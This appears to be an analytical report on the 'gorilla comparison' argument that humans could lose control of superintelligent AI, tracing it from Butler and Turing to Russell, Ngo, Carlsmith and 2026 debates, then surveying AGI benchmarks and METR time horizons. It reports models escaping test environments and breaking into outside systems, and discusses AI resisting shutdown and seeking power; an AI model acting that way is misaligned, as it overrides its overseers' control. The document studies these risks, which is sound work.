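# The comparison of human and machine intelligence as an argument that people could lose control of AI

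## What the comparison claims and where it began

The gorilla comparison is an argument by analogy about artificial intelligence (AI). Gorillas are stronger than people, but whether any are left in a hundred years depends mostly on what people do. The usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. If engineers build machines more intelligent than people, the fate of people could similarly depend on what the machines do. People can threaten gorillas' survival without bearing them any ill will, for example by building a new road or farm.

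Some writers use chimpanzees, horses or small children instead of gorillas, but the argument has the same structure. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gave it in three steps: human intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species; people will build systems with superhuman intelligence; therefore people face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. On this view, staying in charge through the first encounter with such machines, or for the first ten years, would not be enough, because people would need to keep power permanently.

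### The basic terms

In this report, intelligence means the ability to learn, reason and find effective means to ends across many kinds of task. AI researchers settled early on a similar notion, which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, traces back to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Neither definition requires consciousness or good ends, but only the first requires ability across many kinds of task. A chess program that always wins is intelligent at chess by Russell's definition, whereas the human lead over gorillas extends across many tasks.

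Capability is what a system can do on a given class of tasks with the tools and knowledge it has. Intelligence does not guarantee a particular capability. A brilliant seventeenth-century mathematician, for example, could not write software.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as able as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Russell prefers the term "general-purpose AI" and sets a higher standard, requiring that the system can quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where humans, or groups of humans, perform well. A superintelligence is a system far better than people, or large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. The gorilla comparison is about superintelligence, since the gap between people and gorillas is wide.

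Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, even against opposition. Human control is the narrower ability of people to direct, correct or stop an AI system. A powerful machine can still be under human control, as a crane is when its operator can set the load down at any moment. The worry behind the comparison is that people may lose this control once the machine is also more intelligent than they are.

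Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it. If a program breaks out of its test environment and engineers shut it down the next morning, the escape is not a loss of control in this sense, even if it did damage. Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* summarises a podcast in which Russell spoke of a "loss-of-control transition", after which people no longer have a say in what happens. He does not think the transition is sharp. He also described an earlier transition that is harder to notice, the moment when the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time it would take to learn how to prevent it. He said that most of the people he talks to think that moment has already passed.

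### From Butler to Russell

The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the editor by Samuel Butler, who was then farming sheep in the colony and later became a novelist. Darwin's *Origin of Species* had come out less than four years earlier. *Darwin Among the Machines* began with the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of "mechanical life". Butler described machines as a lineage evolving much faster than animals, and he concluded that people were making their own successors. He wrote that man would in time be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

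Butler was already making the animal comparison, though with domestic animals, and he drew a milder moral from it than later writers have. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would need people to tend them. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, though it is hard to know how serious he was. He expected machines to become increasingly self-regulating, and he thought this would do for them what intellect had done for the human race. He signed the letter "Cellarius" and reused the material in his 1872 satire *Erewhon*, according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

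Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped found computer science, centred the argument on thinking. He gave at least two talks on the subject in 1951, including one for The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. In that talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon outstrip the "feeble powers" of people. He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.

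Turing's other talk, a BBC lecture on whether digital computers can think, contains the first discussion of the off switch. He said people might be able to keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but even then they should feel greatly humbled as a species. Pigs or rats could in theory supersede people too, he added, but nobody worries about it because people have lived with them for so long without the animals growing much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. *Mocking AI Panic* reprints his description of it as "remote" but "not astronomically remote".

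I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason to expect it sooner. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument that people could lose control of AI is about whether that condition would hold, which Good discussed only briefly.

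Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the gorilla comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that the fate of humanity would likewise come to depend on the actions of a machine superintelligence. In a talk the following year, he applied the comparison to Turing's off switch. He asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had not switched humanity off, since they had good reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would be much better at this than humans are.

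Russell named this the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where he defined it as the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article he adapted from the book, Russell also used apes to answer Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly had written that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. He called this "cold comfort" to an animal that survives only because people allow it.

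Russell was also more definite than Butler or Turing about the source of the danger. The machines he has in mind pursue fixed objectives that people gave them and specified badly, rather than ambitions of their own. They resist being switched off because a machine that is off cannot achieve its objective. Russell thinks this is the future Turing had in mind, but that reads a lot into a few sentences from 1951. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo broke the comparison into separate claims, in a four-premise version that he called the "second species argument".

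### Hinton and Huang in 2026

For most of this history, the comparison came from satirists, mathematicians and philosophers. It now appears in congressional briefings and on popular podcasts, and Geoffrey Hinton is the person most responsible. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI, and left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers. His early warnings somewhat resembled Butler's. He told a lecture audience that people may be "a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence", a remark the New Statesman set beside Turing's prediction.

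In July 2026, two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that some of their models had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems, which gave Hinton new examples to draw on. At a conference in Las Vegas in early August, according to Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026), Hinton said that AI systems will be more and more able to escape control as they get smarter, and that he did not believe people could keep control of them simply by "outthinking them". Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist on the same panel, objected to "doomerism" and fear-mongering, and equally to utopian talk. Hinton added that nobody really has a clue what AI will be like in ten years.

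Hinton was more specific in a September interview with the *Atlantic*, which *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarised. If someone asked an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, he said, a moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could have a better world to live in. Hinton allowed that greater intelligence might make people safer if the machine's main concern were their well-being, but he said its main concern at present is whatever goal it has. He argued that a system much smarter than people would often take control away from them "because that's the way to get stuff done".

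Later that month, Hinton joined Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). Good had coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

The image that spread most widely came from Hinton's interview with the *Guardian* on 13 October. "Now we're creating alien beings," he said, and he gave people only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He repeated the warning in a British television interview with Kennedy in November (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). The alien image is a variation on the gorilla comparison, with people in the position of natives watching foreign ships arrive.

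He made the comparison most plainly in Toronto that same month, at a lecture series that bears his name. He said that it is rare in nature for something less intelligent to control something more intelligent. He likened people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", except that the gap could be much larger. Field (2026) reported both remarks in *'Sock puppets'*, and also reported that the researcher Paul Christiano told the same audience he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

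Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has been the most prominent objector. He attacks the number that usually accompanies Hinton's warnings, a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe. When the journalist Ezra Klein put the figure to him in September, Huang answered that it was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) also reports his complaint that such forecasts are themselves harmful, for instance because they scare young people away from college. But *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said in the same interview that laboratories should not ship models they cannot control.

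Hinton replied in the *Guardian* interview that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. Someone who hears that a bus has a 10 percent chance of crashing, he said, does not get on it. Huang had charged that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. According to Constantin, Hinton answered that only a few years earlier most people would have laughed at the idea of AI agents going rogue and communicating among themselves, and that now "it's all happened".

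Huang has the stronger case on the number itself, and Hinton had more or less conceded the point before Huang raised it. Scribner notes that Hinton told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate anything precise. It is also unclear what outcome the estimate refers to. Scribner reports the 10 to 20 percent as the chance that AI causes societal collapse, while Constantin reports it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Then on 21 October, Alpañés (2026) published *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, under a headline attributing to him a 1 percent chance that AI "will destroy us". The bus comparison doesn't support the estimate either, since a passenger's odds come from records of actual buses and crashes.

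Hinton's reply does not depend on an exact number. Few people would board the bus even if the risk were 1 percent. If nobody can undo the harm, a rough but honest guess may be reason enough to take precautions, and Huang's complaint about scientific grounding does not answer that point. The complaint also does not address the gorilla comparison, because someone who rejects all of Hinton's percentages can still ask how the less intelligent party would stay in charge.

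### Why the comparison persuades

The comparison is appealing partly because it takes about ten seconds to explain and requires no technical knowledge. A listener who doesn't know what a neural network is has still seen gorillas that people keep behind glass. Hinton's example of a five-year-old requires even less knowledge. Listeners also draw the conclusion themselves, so it feels like something they already knew.

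These facts are about listeners, though, and would hold even if the comparison's conclusion were false. An analogy supports a conclusion about a new case only if whatever produced the outcome in the familiar case is also present in the new one. People differ from gorillas in many ways besides intelligence, including being far more numerous and being able to write. Some differences between machines and people also have no counterpart in the gorilla case, most obviously that people design machines, whereas gorillas did not design humans. Someone has to find out which of these differences produced the outcome. Hinton's remark that examples are scarce in nature comes closer to evidence, since the examples could in principle be counted, but he did not give a count.

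The age of the idea adds little support for it, because the thinkers who held it in different centuries did not reach it independently. Turing had read Butler, Good had worked with Turing, and Russell quotes Turing at the turning point of his own argument.

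## The argument set out premise by premise

With every step stated, the gorilla comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans control the fate of other animals because humans have superior cognitive ability.
2. AI systems will come to exceed humans in that ability.
3. What holds between humans and other animals would also hold between AI systems and humans.
4. Therefore AI systems would control the fate of humans, and humans would lose control.

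Anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion. The premise that AI will exceed humans is a forecast, and a critic of the comparison can grant it for the sake of argument. The premise about animals is causal, so it is true only if humans are in charge of gorillas because they are cleverer. The third premise is the most open to dispute, since it asserts that the analogy works without supporting it.

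*Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page by the research group AI Impacts, gives the argument in nearly this bare form. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.) It splits the premise about animals into the claims that human desires tend to prevail when people and animals want the same land, and that cognitive ability is the reason. Its conclusion is that the arrival of another "species" with superior abilities would take the future out of human hands and make it far less valuable. The claim about value is a large addition, because losing control of the future is different from losing most of what is good in it, and none of the premises connects the two.

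### What a bad outcome needs besides intelligence

People control the fate of both gorillas and their own dogs, and most dogs do well. Some people clear the forest that gorillas live in, while others work as rangers to guard it. What happens to the weaker party depends on what the stronger party wants. So a bad outcome also requires that the AI systems have goals of their own and that those goals conflict with human ones. The numbered argument leaves out both conditions.

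Superior ability does not guarantee control over people. AI Impacts points out that a calculator is better than every human at arithmetic but does not dominate anyone. A system that answered hard scientific questions and did nothing between them could be far more able than its users and still leave them in charge. The argument therefore needs another premise, and AI Impacts quotes one from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. This assumes that the machines would want to be dominant.

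The comparison makes this gap easy to miss because humans already have goals, and people explaining why a forest became a farm usually leave those goals unstated. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, which sets out his second species argument, Richard Ngo attributes human success to both intelligence and "our relentless drive to survive and thrive". If he is right, the premise about animals is incomplete, because cognitive ability explains human control only together with a drive that machines may or may not have.

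### Ngo's four premises and Carlsmith's six

Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) deals with this by making the goals explicit. Ngo still compares AI with the evolution of human intelligence, but no premise of his argument mentions animals. He claims that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
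2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will be misaligned with human goals, meaning that they aim at outcomes people would not want and trade off against what people do want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo expects AI agents to have large goals because many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and because goals learned on small tasks will sometimes grow in scope. He expects misalignment because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. He argues that whether such agents gain control depends on factors including how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well people cooperate.

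Ngo also ranked the premises by his confidence in them, taking each as conditional on the ones before it. He was most confident that people will build superintelligent AI, then that such AIs would gain control, then that their goals would be misaligned. He was least confident that they would be agents with large-scale goals, and he worried that his arguments about goals relied too much on imagining machines as people. The gorilla comparison gives hardly any support to this last premise. Human history is evidence about what intelligence can do for creatures that already have ambitions, so it mainly supports the premise that superintelligent AIs would gain control.

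In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, called the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". He gave it about a page as background before making a longer argument, which starts from AI systems with three features. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or military strategy; they make plans to reach objectives; and they understand the world well enough to see what more power would do for them.

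Carlsmith's argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. The first is that advanced AI systems will become affordable to build, and the second is that people will have good reasons to build them. The third is that systems that never seek power will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look worth using. The fourth is that some of the systems in use will seek power in ways nobody intended, causing damage on the order of a trillion dollars. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly everyone has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results to get about 5 percent. A year later he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

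Carlsmith's argument is longer largely because it separates having a bad goal from seeking power. He imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid for two towns but, in certain storms, supplies electricity to only one of them. Its goal conflicts with what its designers wanted, and people may get hurt. But it does not hack into other computers or resist when engineers take it off the grid, so people have not lost control. Carlsmith thinks that capable planners with bad goals would usually seek power, because power helps with almost any goal (the thesis of instrumental convergence), but he treats this as an empirical claim that could be false.

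The short version of the argument needs most of the same assumptions as the longer one but doesn't state them. The longer one can therefore look weaker, because a critic can see more places to attack it. Stating the premises also makes disagreement more precise. Someone who thinks that AI systems will never be agents can reject a specific numbered premise in Ngo's version, but can only say that the gorilla comparison seems off. Still, Carlsmith wrote in a later piece, quoted by AI Impacts, that he often uses the short version when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk.

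### How to judge an argument by analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument from analogy. A familiar case, the source, resembles a new case, the target, in certain known respects. The source has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too, or a similar one.

This form alone admits far too many weak arguments, a failing that Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* describes as long recognised. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, are lit by it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that living creatures inhabit them. The resemblances were real, but Reid had no account of how a moon or a rotation produces life.

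Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, analysed the problem in the 1960s using a table with the source in one column and the target in the other. The rows show how the two cases resemble each other and differ, while each column shows the connections within a single case, especially the causal ones. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Hesse thought a fruitful scientific analogy depends on these causal relations. Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford entry, developed Hesse's account. He requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature to be inferred, and a reason to think the same connection could hold in the target.

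A case from pharmacology comes much closer to meeting this standard. In 1934 Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds with a structure similar to morphine's, and noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Only morphine was known to do that. He guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects too. The two drugs were similar in chemical structure, which plausibly causes a drug's effects, and the curled tail suggested that the same cause was at work. Tests on other animals and then on people showed that he was right.

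The gorilla comparison fits into the same kind of table.

| Humans and gorillas | AI systems and humans | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have far greater cognitive ability | A superintelligence would have far greater ability, by definition | Yes, if anyone builds one |
| Humans have drives that evolution gave them | Any goals would come out of training | Unknown |
| Humans want land that gorillas live on | A conflict depends on what the goals are | Unknown |
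| Humans have hands, large numbers and inherited technology | AI systems have whatever access people grant or fail to deny them | In part |
| Gorillas had no say in how humans turned out | People build, train and test AI systems | No |
| Gorillas could not see the danger coming | People have written about it since 1863 | No |

Only the resemblance in the top row can reliably support the argument. The argument therefore depends on whether superior ability is enough to produce control without the features in the other rows. In one of his objections, Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. So a large gap in intelligence does not always put the more intelligent animal in control.

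A defender can answer that the gap has to include some particular ability that chimpanzees lack, such as long-range planning or making tools that improve from one generation to the next. This is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because showing that machines would be more intelligent is no longer enough. The defender now has to name the ability and show that it would give machines the same kind of advantage over humans. If inherited culture and technology matter more than individual brainpower, as some researchers hold, the comparison needs a further step. Carlsmith sketches one when he notes that artificial agents could also form groups and use technology.

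How much these gaps matter depends on what the analogy is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that calling a conclusion plausible can mean either that it has some degree of probability, which John Stuart Mill thought every relevant resemblance would raise a little, or that it passes an initial screening and deserves investigation. The gorilla comparison easily passes the screening, but it is a poor source of probabilities because nobody knows how to fill in the rows about goals.

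Ngo similarly distinguished how likely the second species argument is to be correct from how seriously people should take it. He borrowed an example from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within a century, and people should prepare even if they doubt it. But he warned against arguing that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1 percent, partly because a chance that low would probably mean that the concepts behind the argument were confused.

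### Gorillas did not design humans

Carlsmith considers the row about design more important than the mice. Chimpanzees "did nothing to intentionally steer" the evolutionary process that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of the process that produces AI.

This is a strong objection, and its defenders can add that designers choose what a system trains on and which behaviour earns a reward. Designers can also run the system in a test environment before anyone relies on it, and retrain it if they dislike what they see. Gorillas had no such control over how humans evolved. Evolution also often favoured creatures that sought power, while developers will presumably train against any power-seeking they can observe. Carlsmith grants that last point and says it would be great news if such training turned out to be easy.

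He replies that steering a process does not guarantee control over its result. Most current AI comes from a kind of search, in which developers specify a test of good performance and an automatic procedure adjusts the system until it does well. The procedure selects only for behaviour, and several different objectives can produce the same behaviour during training.

Suppose developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system could learn to look for the exit or for green arrows, and its training scores would be the same either way. The difference would show only when someone put the arrow somewhere else. The developers rewarded the system for exactly what they wanted, which was reaching the exit, so this failure differs from the one Russell emphasises, in which people give a machine a badly specified objective.

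Carlsmith's large-scale example is human evolution. Natural selection in effect tested for passing on genes, but it produced people who care about sex, status and avoiding injury, and who use birth control. In Ackley and Littman's computer simulation of evolution, creatures could hide from predators in trees. They grew so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them. Carlsmith suggests that substitute goals like these might develop in place of the real one because they are often simpler to learn and give quicker feedback. For example, our ancestors could not have had the concept of a gene, but they felt pain immediately.

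The reply defeats the claim that designers are safe simply because they are designers, but it does not show that they will fail. Carlsmith calls the frequency of such failures an open empirical question. He also lists reasons for hope: the systems that do best on a test might really care about what it measures, and researchers might learn to read a system's objectives from its internal workings.

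The reply also replaces the gorilla analogy with one in which evolution is the designer and humans are the product. The new analogy has its own weakness, because evolution could not look ahead or inspect what it was making, and engineers can do both to some extent. The design objection therefore succeeds against the numbered argument as written. Gorillas had no influence over humans, but humans have a good deal over AI, so what holds between humans and gorillas can't simply be assumed to hold between AI and humans. Whether that influence is enough is a question about training methods, and the gorilla comparison provides no evidence either way.

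### What "smarter" leaves out

Mike Brock, who writes the newsletter *Notes from the Circus*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, written after he listened to several political podcasts about superintelligence, Brock (2026) complains that guests bring up animals before anyone has established what intelligence means. He wants hosts to ask which of the animal's properties the guest is attributing to the software, and how anyone established that the software has them. Answering that the software will be much smarter relies again on the undefined idea of intelligence.

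Brock's main objection is that the word "smarter" covers several separate claims, each of which needs its own argument. The reasoning moves from a system getting better at a task to its being generally smarter, then to its being able to pursue a future of its own choosing, and soon to human extinction. Brock writes that the gorilla comparison supplies "a picture of helplessness" without showing which capacities would make people helpless before a machine.

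This is a fair description of the short version, and it matches the table. But other writers had already met his demand. Carlsmith uses "more intelligent than humans" to mean only better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and he invites readers who dislike the word "intelligent" to substitute the list. He isn't worried that the list has many items because houses also differ in many ways, he says, and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack.

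Carlsmith's six premises concern systems that outperform the best people at specific tasks that bring power, so they do not depend on the word "intelligence". This answers Brock's request to say what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who may resist. Someone who can break into computer networks, persuade officials or out-plan an army has a recognisable route to power, and so would a machine that could do these things better.

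A drawback of this answer is that Carlsmith picks out the tasks by the power they bring, which partly builds the link between ability and power into his definition. It remains open whether machines will get that good at those tasks, and whether the tasks will still bring power once many machines can do them. Carlsmith concedes that the answer to the second question can change as technology and society change.

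Brock's other complaint, about goals, is that a program can select actions that lead to an outcome without caring about the outcome, and that a machine can resist interruption without fearing death. This is true, but it does not refute the argument about control, because engineers who cannot stop a program have the same problem whether or not it minds being stopped. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if treating it as one correctly predicts what it does, even if it feels nothing. Brock himself accepts that software connected to important systems can do destructive work.

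### How people argue about it in practice

Brock was generalising from the podcasts he happened to hear. In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025), the management and organisation scholars Truong, Puranam and Koçak studied podcast arguments about AI more systematically. They analysed 463 transcripts of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives.

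Language models did the coding. Two separately summarised what each guest said about AI and broke it into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and a third compared and merged the results. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a moral judgement, and added unstated premises that the conclusion required. The researchers then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and looked for the first point where the two chains conflicted.

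A September 2026 revision covers 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and groups the reasoning behind them into recurring patterns. One pattern, "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable", is close to the gorilla comparison. Its reasoning is that AI surpasses human intelligence, a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, humans therefore cannot control or contest the AI, and catastrophe may follow. This pattern appeared in only 6 chains of reasoning, from 4 speakers.

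Pessimists, who had two or three hours to talk, added the premise of conflicting goals more than twice as often as they relied on the gap alone, in 14 chains from 12 speakers. Brock's guests may have had less time. Five optimists argued, in 6 chains, that the drive to dominate comes from natural selection rather than intelligence, so machines people design would lack it. The counts are small, come from a single show whose guests were mostly men, and depend on how language models sorted the material, so they are weak evidence of how common each argument is among the public.

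Truong and colleagues also give some support to Brock's suspicion that speakers leave too much unsaid. In the original version, 96 percent of the chains about AI contained at least one unstated premise, and speakers left about half of their definitions unstated. The revision found that disputes about existential risk began with a clash of definitions no more often than expected. In the original, 17 percent of them began that way, when the share of definitions among all premises would predict about 4 percent, and this had looked like good evidence that people were talking past each other about words like "intelligence". Both versions found that disputes began with causes and forecasts more often than expected, and with moral judgements less often.

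The researchers sorted the disputes about causes in the original version and found the same conflict throughout. One side treats AI as an artefact that people design, and the other as the product of a process that can surprise its designers. Their worked example contrasts Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible. LeCun compared AI to jet engines, which became safe through decades of gradual improvement. Yampolskiy held that modern AI emerges from training that its makers poorly understand, so no amount of testing can rule out a dangerous surprise. Truong and colleagues think research can narrow disagreements about whether human control would work but cannot fully resolve them.

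## What "human level" means

The second premise of the gorilla comparison is that AI systems will come to exceed humans in cognitive ability. Whether a machine is above or below human level depends on which people it is compared with, on which tasks, with which tools, and on whether the people work alone or together. People who use the argument tend to simplify this by picturing human level as a single point on a line, with machines below it at first and above it later.

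A system that drafts contracts better than most adults may still draft them worse than most lawyers, and may be useless at negotiating them. A large company can design a jet engine, which one well-educated adult could not do alone.

What people can do also depends on their tools, which keep changing. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The researchers asked all participants to make the same model-training script run faster, and randomly gave each of them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the others got in eight. This was a single task, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other work. Still, the newer model considerably increased what a skilled person could do in a day.

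### Scoring cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive skills are at least as broad and as deep as those of a well-educated adult. It compares the AI with one such adult, not with the combined knowledge of all educated people, and it leaves out physical skills.

"A Definition of AGI" divides cognition into ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It makes each domain worth 10 percent of the total and adapts tests that psychologists give to people. A system that passes everything scores 100 percent and counts as an AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent.

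| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The researchers gave the domains equal weight to reward breadth, and other weights would have produced a different total, so GPT-5's 57 percent does not mean it was a little over halfway to being an adult's equal. The total also hides differences between domains. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, so it could not keep learning on the job as a new employee does.

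The scale also stops at the adult's level. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, where the tests run from arithmetic to calculus, so a later system that solves famous open problems would earn no more points there. The score is therefore useful for finding what a system still lacks, but it cannot measure how far it has surpassed people, which is what the gorilla comparison is about.

Google DeepMind's framework could place a system higher up the human range. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties, including several that the earlier list doesn't treat as separate domains, such as attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Evaluators would first test the AI on many unpublished tasks for each faculty. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative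 sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, and work out what percentage of them the AI outperforms on each faculty.

The result is a profile across ten faculties instead of a total score. A system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real work, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. Being above the median on all ten is a more demanding standard than "as good as the median person" suggests, because few people meet it. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would. They are related, so the real share is larger, but meeting the standard would still be unusual for a person.

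A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would still score below the best people. The top 1% of adults is tens of millions of people worldwide, including most of the specialists anyone would call on to contain a dangerous machine. Burnell and colleagues say that no practical sample would capture the full range of human ability. They illustrate the method with hypothetical systems and report large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

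Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often do not reveal how the parts fit together. They admit that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. For questions about control, however, testing the whole system seems right, because people would have to deal with everything the system could do, whichever part of it did the work.

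### How METR's time horizon works

METR measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, rather than dividing the mind into parts, and it judges a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the time the model spends working.

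To calculate it, METR runs each model six times on every task in a large collection and records the successes and failures. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In symbols:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50 percent horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model has a 20 percent chance on an 8-hour task and an 80 percent chance on a 30-minute task, so its 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes.

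The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original collection. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

METR is unusually clear about which people it compares AI with. They are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares a 2-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time. The tasks are also better defined than most work, with precise instructions and results that a program can usually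 score.

The choice of tasks and people affects the answer a good deal. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models had not changed. METR had also replaced its testing software, but it attributes only a small share of the shifts to that.

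In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) asked what would happen if METR's human times were systematically too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another. Every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be about 4 hours or 23 hours. The speed of improvement is much more certain, because the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR estimated this doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at 131 days for models released since 2023.

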